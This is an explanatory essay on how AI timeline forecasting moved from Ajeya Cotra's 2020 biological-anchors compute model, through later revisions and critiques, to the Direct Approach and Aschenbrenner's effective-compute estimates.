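# How AI timeline forecasting moved from compute requirements to measured capabilities

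## The 2020 forecast from brain-sized computing requirements

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or of effect on the world. A common target is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such system existed to study in 2020, so forecasters needed something measurable that they could relate to it. The most respected forecasts of the early 2020s used computation. Forecasters used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then asked when a developer could afford that much. After 2023, they gradually turned to measurements of what AI systems can do, above all the length of the tasks they complete.

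The older method measures computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, more than any other training run of 2019, and cost roughly $1 million.

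Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. One example, from *The least understood driver of AI progress* by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which language models now use. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

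Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used these quantities to estimate a date for transformative AI (TAI). Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020. That period began soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 and ended soon after it released GPT-3. She released the report as a draft that September and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

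She asked in which year a developer could afford the compute to train a single transformative model. A later Epoch AI explainer splits this into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and how likely it is that someone could pay for that much in a given year. Most of the report is about the compute requirement, because nobody had a trend to extend for it. She had to take her starting points from biology, and quantities used this way are called biological anchors.

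### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 designs would need about ten times that, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). Existing networks performed a fairly stable number of operations per parameter, and at that ratio the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

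The amount of training then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with model size. Experiments with existing networks suggested an exponent α of about 0.8. H is the training horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

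Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour and a K of 1,700. That gives 3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she thought optimistic for 2020, training the model would have cost $200 million. That cost would help explain why nobody had built one.

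### The training horizon

The training horizon (H), which Cotra calls the "effective horizon length", is how much experience a model must process before it gets feedback on its performance. (It differs from the time horizon that the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025, which measures the length of the tasks that finished systems can complete.) A language model gets feedback on each predicted word immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to run a research programme might get feedback only after a year. Since H multiplies everything else in the formula, moving from a second to a year means training takes about thirty million times as much compute for a model of the same size.

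Cotra considered horizon lengths from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still far less useful than a person in nearly any job that involves language. A transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do, and nobody seemed close to writing a training algorithm that good. Developers would probably have to train a network to become an efficient learner, which is known as meta-learning. Evolution had produced efficient learners in animals, with feedback that arrived about once per generation. If it takes months or years of experience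 to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one, each data point has to be that long.

She also gave reasons why researchers might need much less. Human raters can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to help later. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. A model may need only a few long examples if the long-range part of a skill is simple. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes, a fraction of a game, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

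Real training would mix skills with different horizon lengths, and the overall horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one toy model in the report, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon one step longer, and so on up to 32 years. The overall horizon is 4.4 subjective years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. Cotra initially leaned toward thinking that long-horizon learning would account for most of the training compute, but ended up unsure.

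She therefore divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium range from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long range from about 12 days to about 32 years. The median compute requirement is about 10^31 FLOP for the short range, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long.

### Six anchors and their weights

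These three cases start from the brain's rate of computation. Cotra added three other anchors and weighted each of the six by her probability that it came closest to the true minimum requirement.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's rate of computation | 10^31 | 20% |
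| Genome | The brain's rate, and the information in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's rate of computation | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's rate of computation | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

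The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP, only ten times the AlphaStar run. Cotra raised this to 10^27, partly because the things people make tend to cost thousands of times more to produce than their natural counterparts. That still seemed too low to her, because if so little compute were enough, some company could already have bought it and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of this anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28. This adjustment depends on the assumption that companies would have noticed the opportunity.

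For the genome anchor, she set the number of parameters equal to the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. She kept the long horizon. Her main doubt came from mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the compute needed for learning to learn, the video game model above would have cost two or three million dollars to train, and researchers who had tried for years would presumably have succeeded.

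The evolution anchor is the crudest of the six, and Cotra spent less time on it than on any other. She assumed that 10^16 seconds had passed since the first neurons appeared, that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. The anchor serves mainly as an upper bound, since she thought it about 90% likely that this much compute or less would be enough.

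Her weights follow from a few judgments of that kind, which no measurement available in 2020 could settle. She put the chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would suffice at 80%, though she could see how someone might say one third. She gave medium horizons the most weight because the shortcuts described above seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, but less likely to shorten it to seconds.

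### From a requirement to a year

Algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending determine how fast the affordable amount of compute approaches the requirement. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mostly on a single result about image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative task. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had spent the least time on this input. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to jump until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's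 GDP, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

If growth were steady, the date would come from one line of arithmetic:

years to go = log(requirement / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose better algorithms and cheaper hardware each double effective compute every 2.5 years, and higher spending doubles it every two years. Together, they produce 1.3 doublings a year, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold annually. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP. At this rate, closing the gap takes about 29 years from 2020, which gives 2049.

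The actual model has faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once the limits take effect, and it uses the whole distribution of requirements instead of one value. For each year, it adds up the probabilities of the requirements that the year's effective compute would meet. The resulting probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting precision. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement lay above the evolution anchor.

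The formula also shows how much different errors matter. At 2.5-fold annual growth, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds two and a half years, so even the difference between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors amounts to less than two decades. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait. With growth of about six times a year, the 29 years would have been 15. The forecast later proved furthest off on growth, especially in algorithms.

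The model estimates the year in which someone could afford the training run. Cotra thought it somewhat overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could cause delays. Over longer periods, she expected it to understate them, because researchers would have had time to find cheaper approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Why forecasters trusted it

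In 2020, forecasters had little evidence of a trend in AI ability that they could extend. AlphaStar played only one game. GPT-3 handled many language tasks, but Cotra judged that most were ones a person would finish in under a minute without having to learn anything new. Her framework implied that current models should be somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice. She found this consistent with what she saw, though it is hard to think of a test that would have shown otherwise. Researchers disagreed widely even about which systems were impressive.

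Compute was much easier to work with because it has a unit and there were decades of records on its price. There was also good reason to think that a lack of compute had held AI back. Epoch AI points out that many successful techniques had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, suggested that more compute would continue to improve performance.

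The method also looked more scientific than the alternatives. One admirer, in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, compared it to the climate models used to forecast warming, and listed extrapolating AI performance over time among the "lower-tier methods". The same commenter stressed that anyone who disagreed with Cotra could enter different numbers and still use the framework. This flexibility made the report useful for debate, but it also means that the output depends heavily on the distribution of requirements, the part with the least evidence behind it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy and so was not a neutral judge, wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that he found no other forecast of transformative AI as informative.

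The report was still well regarded outside the foundation in early 2023. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compared the main models and forecasts for Epoch AI, whose staff weighted them by their own judgment. Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of TAI timelines*, reported that the team found Cotra's the most compelling of the "inside-view" models, which are built from the mechanics of AI progress, though the team did not necessarily endorse its conclusions. Among forecasts based on experts' judgment, the team preferred the one from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Its median was already earlier than the report's, at 2043 in Epoch AI's summary.

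## Correcting the inputs of the compute forecast, from 2022

From 2022, several forecasters reran Cotra's model with their own inputs. They still asked when a developer could afford enough compute, but argued about the numbers. Most arrived at earlier dates, and so did Cotra.

### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of its arrival at roughly 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These were overall judgments rather than the output of a new model, and she expected them to keep changing.

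Her most important reason was a lower bar for what would count as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because those systems would speed up the development of better ones. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the whole field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

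The lower bar also changed Cotra's view of the training horizon. She had favoured longer horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. A model that writes machine-learning code can manage without this ability, since it works close to its training data and has an enormous amount of code to learn from. Cotra stressed that she had seen little evidence of efficient learning taking less compute to train, but she had come to think that the first transformative systems could do without it. She therefore put significant weight on a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, compared with one for a language model, so the new anchor requires about a thirtieth of the compute.

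Her remaining reasons mattered less. She had extended the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms as simple lines, without accounting for the extra investment that profitable products would attract or the part of the research that early AI systems would do. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold annual growth, correcting that error alone moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

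The list did not include a higher estimate of past algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be the input that mattered most. One commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, because they had heard that newer data suggested one year.

A 2022 result from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla was one of the considerations on the other side. It suggested that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, which raises the exponent in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to 1. Because she had based the model's size on the brain, her compute requirement went up. Some readers found this strange, since developers had just learned how to train better models with the same compute. One of them worked out that the direction of the change depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The new rule calls for more data, and so more compute, for a model of a given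 size, but less compute for a given level of performance. Fixing the size makes sense only if the brain uses its resources close to optimally, which several commenters doubted because a person cannot read the whole internet.

Cotra also acknowledged incentives that could bias her. A large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast slowly. But most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon, which gave her a reason to shorten it.

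### Other forecasters' inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, later of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reran Cotra's 2020 model with his own inputs. He got a median of 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. He said he had collected his disagreements before seeing whether they moved the date earlier or later.

He thought algorithmic efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra had estimated 2 to 3.5 years. Transformers seemed to be improving faster than the image models she had relied on. Her estimate also left out progress in the compilers and software libraries that get more work out of each chip. He also expected AI systems to help with the research.

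Hobbhahn also lowered the compute requirement. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would perform ten times as many operations per second as the brain, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third as many as the brain. He argued that people learn from far less data than neural networks need, and may have larger brains to compensate. In Cotra's formula, a model that performs more operations per second also has more parameters and needs more data, so training compute rises with the 1.8th power of the model's speed. Lowering the speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about seven years of 2.5-fold annual growth. A good part of his 16-year revision therefore came from a quantity that he could not measure any better than Cotra could.

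Hobbhahn's other main objection was to the model's structure. Cotra had used a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for inputs such as the speed of algorithmic progress. He thought this made the model overconfident. If the requirement were known to be exactly 11.5 orders of magnitude away, but growth could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, the wait could be anywhere from 12 to 29 years. A forecast with a single growth rate leaves out this uncertainty.

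Only one of his changes pushed the date later, which was his assumption that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra expected. He withdrew that change in December 2023, after work with Epoch AI that took account of the low-precision arithmetic used in AI chips. By then his median was 2030 or earlier, and he thought even the most aggressive version of his model, which had a median of 2032, was too conservative.

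The same framework could also produce much later dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* combined Cotra's compute requirements with hardware, spending and algorithm forecasts from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median moved to about 2090, mainly because the participants expected spending to grow and the price of compute to fall more slowly. The participants were experienced forecasters, and spending was much easier to observe than the compute requirement, but their spending forecast was far too low. They predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost less than OpenAI had already spent on GPT-4 in 2022, which Epoch AI estimated at about $50 million.

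In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research before they can do all of it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Three forecasters in November 2023

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka moderated a three-hour written discussion between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each gave a median estimate of the time until AI systems could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

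Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from her compute model and Davidson's extension of it, but Kokotajlo put the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower. He had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain, and he thought that nearly all of the training could have a short horizon. He guessed that, alongside 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, developers might need at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. Both parts come to about 10^14 seconds of experience, so the long tasks would only double the training compute. Under Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the average data point lasts thousands of seconds or more, which raises the compute by the same factor.

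Cotra had come to see large language models plus a lot of engineering as the default route. She still expected this route to take more compute and more work than Kokotajlo did, because models were poor at learning new things on the job and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She had also been surprised by how slowly useful products had appeared. Kokotajlo doubted that four orders of magnitude of training compute separated GPT-4 from a system that could work as a remote engineer at OpenAI, but a gap of that size seemed about right to Cotra.

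This disagreement made more than the few years' difference that its size would normally imply, because Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected compute to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. Developers could keep raising their budgets for three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. Further growth would then depend on building more chip factories, so a requirement just beyond what the fast period could supply would take much longer to meet. Cotra put the chance of reaching the remote-work milestone before the slowdown at about 25%, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

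Most of the nine-year gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra came from their different estimates of the requirement. Erdil's estimate of 40 years was 27 years longer than Cotra's, mostly because he trusted the framework less. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. Assuming such a model was correct, he roughly agreed with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to the milestone and fell back on much longer timescales. Overall, he gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years.

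Cotra and Erdil also thought that Kokotajlo's schedule left too little room for delays. He replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to discount a trend. Nobody halves the slope of decades of steady progress in computer chips to allow for setbacks. This argument helps with the growth rate, where there was a trend to extend, but there was no such trend for the requirement.

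Erdil's median scenario soon looked too slow in at least one respect: it had AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and they reached that standard in 2025. Cotra's timelines also became much shorter. In 2022, benchmark results had been near the bottom of her list of reasons for shortening them, but about a year after the discussion she explained in a comment that AI agents were improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had helped to fund tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected models to take two to three years to saturate these tests, meaning to succeed so often that the results no longer distinguished the best models, but it now looked like one to one and a half years.

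### Comparing the inputs with the data

By 2025, forecasters could compare several of the inputs with actual outcomes. John Crox did this for Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020 and its projections based on companies' plans. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

| Factor | Growth per year in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | Growth per year in Epoch AI's figures |
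|---|---|---|
| Spending and compute per dollar | Close to Epoch AI's figures | Included in physical compute |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included in physical compute |
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the assumed total of 3.6 divided by 1.3. (The total is higher than the 2.5-fold growth in the examples above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.) Physical compute alone grew as fast as the forecasts had assumed for compute and algorithms combined.

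Alexander describes the distance that the 2020 forecast had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. The formula from the previous section turns this into years:

12 / log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the assumed growth rate gives a date of 2042, and the measured rate gives 2032. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Correcting that input alone to 3.0-fold shortens the wait from 22 years to 13.

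In the image-recognition study behind Cotra's estimate, Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the score of AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The most recent needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required fell about 1.7-fold a year. Had Cotra used this rate instead of lowering it, the wait would have been 18 years, so her caution added about four years. The study's low figure added another five.

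Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, and most of the improvements had already been made. Developers of leading models were working on problems with far more room for improvement, so Cotra's adjustment had gone in the wrong direction.

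Her critics' estimates were closer, but also too low. Hobbhahn's best guess implies 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold progress a year. In the 2023 discussion, Erdil suggested that algorithms doubled effective compute each year, and both Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed. The weakness of this input was clear even without the later data. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out briefly, in a longer critique, that the whole algorithm forecast rested on this one study.

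With the new inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Crox changed both the growth figures and the compute requirement to get this date, although Alexander presents it as the effect of Epoch AI's growth figures. Crox started from 2040, the date that Davidson's interactive model gave for full automation of the economy. The growth figures alone moved it only to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, this implies that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP of effective compute instead of 10^36, which moves the date to late 2028. The final figure of about 2030 also allows for compute growth to slow as training runs become too expensive. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to base on data, and thought that anything from 1% to 10% was defensible.

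### Whether a better date supports the method

Alexander concludes that the structure of the 2020 forecast was sound and that one badly estimated input ruined the result. He argues that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people now expect. He also thinks the much-criticised choice of anchors made little difference. Some were too high and others too low, and the forecast gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

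The formula gives some support for this. If effective compute grew steadily from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it would reach each of Cotra's median requirements in roughly the following years.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

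An extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the forecast date by almost two years at the assumed growth rate and by about one year at the measured rate. Faster growth therefore reduces the error in the date from choosing the wrong anchor. The later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early, since spending cannot grow at this pace indefinitely. Even so, the table shows how much the forecast depended on the growth rate.

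The table is useful only if the true requirement lies somewhere among the anchors, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had disputed. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected some change in methods to make the calculation irrelevant. People could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, for reasons that no trend in engine power would have captured. He also argued for earlier dates. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, and if existing methods worked sooner, the date would be earlier anyway.

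A 2026 reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong addressed the first of these objections. Multiplying several rough guesses often gives a good estimate because the errors partly cancel, but only if every guess is roughly right. With five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the typical error in the product is only a factor of about five. If one guess has no connection to the real quantity, the result can be wrong by any amount. Averaging over several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind all of them has the same fault. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which nematodes perform over 90% of the computation. The number of worms in the ancient world has no clear bearing on how much compute an AI developer needs.

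Alexander and this critic also disagree about whether methods changed. Alexander points out that the scaling laws mostly held and that progress since 2020 was smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected. He sees one relevant break, around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation while answering a question, but he considers it too small to explain the forecast's error. The critic considers it exactly the kind of change that Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4, but by the critic's estimate it took at most about ten times as much training compute, whereas earlier generations had each taken a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter partly defended Cotra, arguing that computation at the time of use quickly becomes expensive, so it brings a limited gain and leaves the longer trend in place. The smooth trends are still a success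 for Cotra, because many people in 2020 expected deep learning to stall.

The agreement on 2030 is much weaker evidence. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander can compare the corrected forecast only with other people's current expectations, which are not independent of the forecast. For example, Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent advocates of early dates, said in the 2023 discussion that the compute model was his starting point.

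Alexander's evidence on the requirement itself does not rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. He rejects that anchor because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours and have not become transformative. But Cotra's training horizon is the amount of experience in each data point, and a model trained on short data points may be able to complete long tasks. At the corrected growth rate, effective compute would reach this anchor's median in about 2028, so the anchor remains possible. The lifetime anchor has done worse, since effective compute should have passed its median in 2025.

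Forecasters cannot tell from a date of 2030 which input was wrong, because the date depends on both the compute requirement and the growth rate. Alexander got an early date by raising the growth rate. A commenter on the tournament comparison reported getting a median of about 2030 by changing only Cotra's distribution of compute requirements. Crox changed both inputs. Forecasters can use Epoch AI's data to settle the argument about growth, but they cannot learn how much compute is enough by measuring compute alone. To estimate that, they needed to know what AI systems could do at each level of compute, and by 2023 they had several generations of language models to compare.

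## Dropping the brain and counting effective compute, 2023 to 2024

The leading compute forecasts stopped relying on biology in two steps. In 2023, Epoch AI researchers replaced brain-based estimates with a calculation based on how well language models predict text. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, measured how much effective compute separated GPT-2 from GPT-4 and argued, without calculating a requirement, that another increase of about that size could be enough for AGI.

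### From prediction loss to a compute requirement

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out what Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They objected that Cotra's anchors spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Her model also made predictions only about human-level AI, so nobody could test it on the weaker systems that already existed.

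Their alternative starts from loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. They used the scaling law that DeepMind had published with Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because human writing is partly unpredictable. DeepMind estimated the remaining constants from experiments. For any amount of compute, the law gives the lowest loss a developer can reach and the balance between N and D that achieves it.

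The excess loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a judge gets when trying to work out whether a person or the model wrote a text. An ideal judge, who knows all the probabilities, starts at even odds and adds up this evidence until reaching a chosen level of confidence. Human judges miss most of it, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a slowdown factor S. At 90% confidence, the average number of tokens a judge must read is roughly:

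k ≈ 1.76 × S / (L − E)

Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25. An ideal judge could therefore recognise its writing after about seven tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

The forecaster then has to choose a value of k for the work in question. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if an expert cannot tell them apart over a long enough stretch. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to distinguish a model's play from another grandmaster's. Few games last that long, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For transformative AI, they averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the required length, and about 10 to 290 for the slowdown factor.

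The middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50, gives a requirement of around 10^35 FLOP. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gave 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as his central estimate with 2022 algorithms and 10^40 as a reasonable upper bound. Like Cotra, he still needed forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms to turn a requirement into a date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines all of these. Its developers concluded that current trends would probably produce AI with dramatic effects on science and the economy within several decades, but warned that the model's output was not their overall view.

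The answer is extremely sensitive to the two guesses. Excess loss falls so slowly with compute that making the indistinguishable text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. If the guesses are independent, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the requirement are about 14 orders of magnitude apart. The method was hardly more precise than Cotra's, but experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for judging quickly and accurately whether a person had written it. They also suggested testing the method on chess and Go, where developers already know how much compute they needed. They had run neither test when they published.

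They call their result a soft upper bound because a system can be competent without passing for human, as Go programs are. But it is an upper bound only if producing text indistinguishable from a human's implies being able to do the work competently. A scientific paper reports the outcome of months of effort, most of which nobody writes down. A model might write a convincing results section without being able to run the experiment, and a judge who reads only the paper could miss this.

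Barnett and Besiroglu's definition allows for a stronger judge who has tools and unlimited time and could check the results. This makes the assumption more plausible but the bound much higher. A judge who is ten times better at noticing differences has a slowdown factor ten times smaller, which raises the compute requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude. Using average loss is also a problem, because one wrong step can ruin a proof while barely changing the average.

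### Aschenbrenner's count

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. By AGI, he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

He took the physical compute from Epoch AI's estimates. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 in 2020 about 3 × 10^23, and GPT-4, released in 2023, between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. He put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Over the longer term, training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year.

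He used the same yearly rate for algorithmic efficiency. Four years at that rate would add two orders of magnitude, but he allowed for as little as one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, and OpenAI had reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so there may have been only two years of algorithmic progress to count.

He called the third source of progress "unhobbling". It covers changes that let people get more out of a trained model, such as giving it tools, letting it reason step by step, or adding scaffolding (software that organises its work on a longer task).

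| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (orders of magnitude) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot, no number | From chatbot to agent, no number |

Together, the two yearly rates multiply effective compute by ten each year, close to the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's later figures. That makes four orders of magnitude over four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, which would require physical compute to grow faster than its trend. He thought a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which would supply two orders of magnitude, was very likely by the end of 2027. He thought one costing over $100 billion, which would supply nearly three, was only plausible.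 Without the larger cluster, effective compute would grow less than it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner based this calculation on past models instead of the brain. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's, GPT-3's to an elementary school pupil's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude of effective compute had taken models from preschool to the end of high school, another five would take them to the level of experts with PhDs. With this method, the forecaster uses past models to estimate how much improvement each order of magnitude brings, then judges how much more improvement is needed. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so five more orders of magnitude would be about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with the methods of GPT-4's time, which is near the bottom of Barnett's central range.

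The comparison with school ages is the weakest part of the count. Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed", and he had no evidence that the step from student to researcher is as large as the step from preschooler to student. He had much better evidence that scores would keep rising. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% in 2021, 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024, far more than forecasters had expected. These results make it reasonable to expect further improvement from more effective compute, but they do not show what score on any test would mean a model could do a researcher's job.

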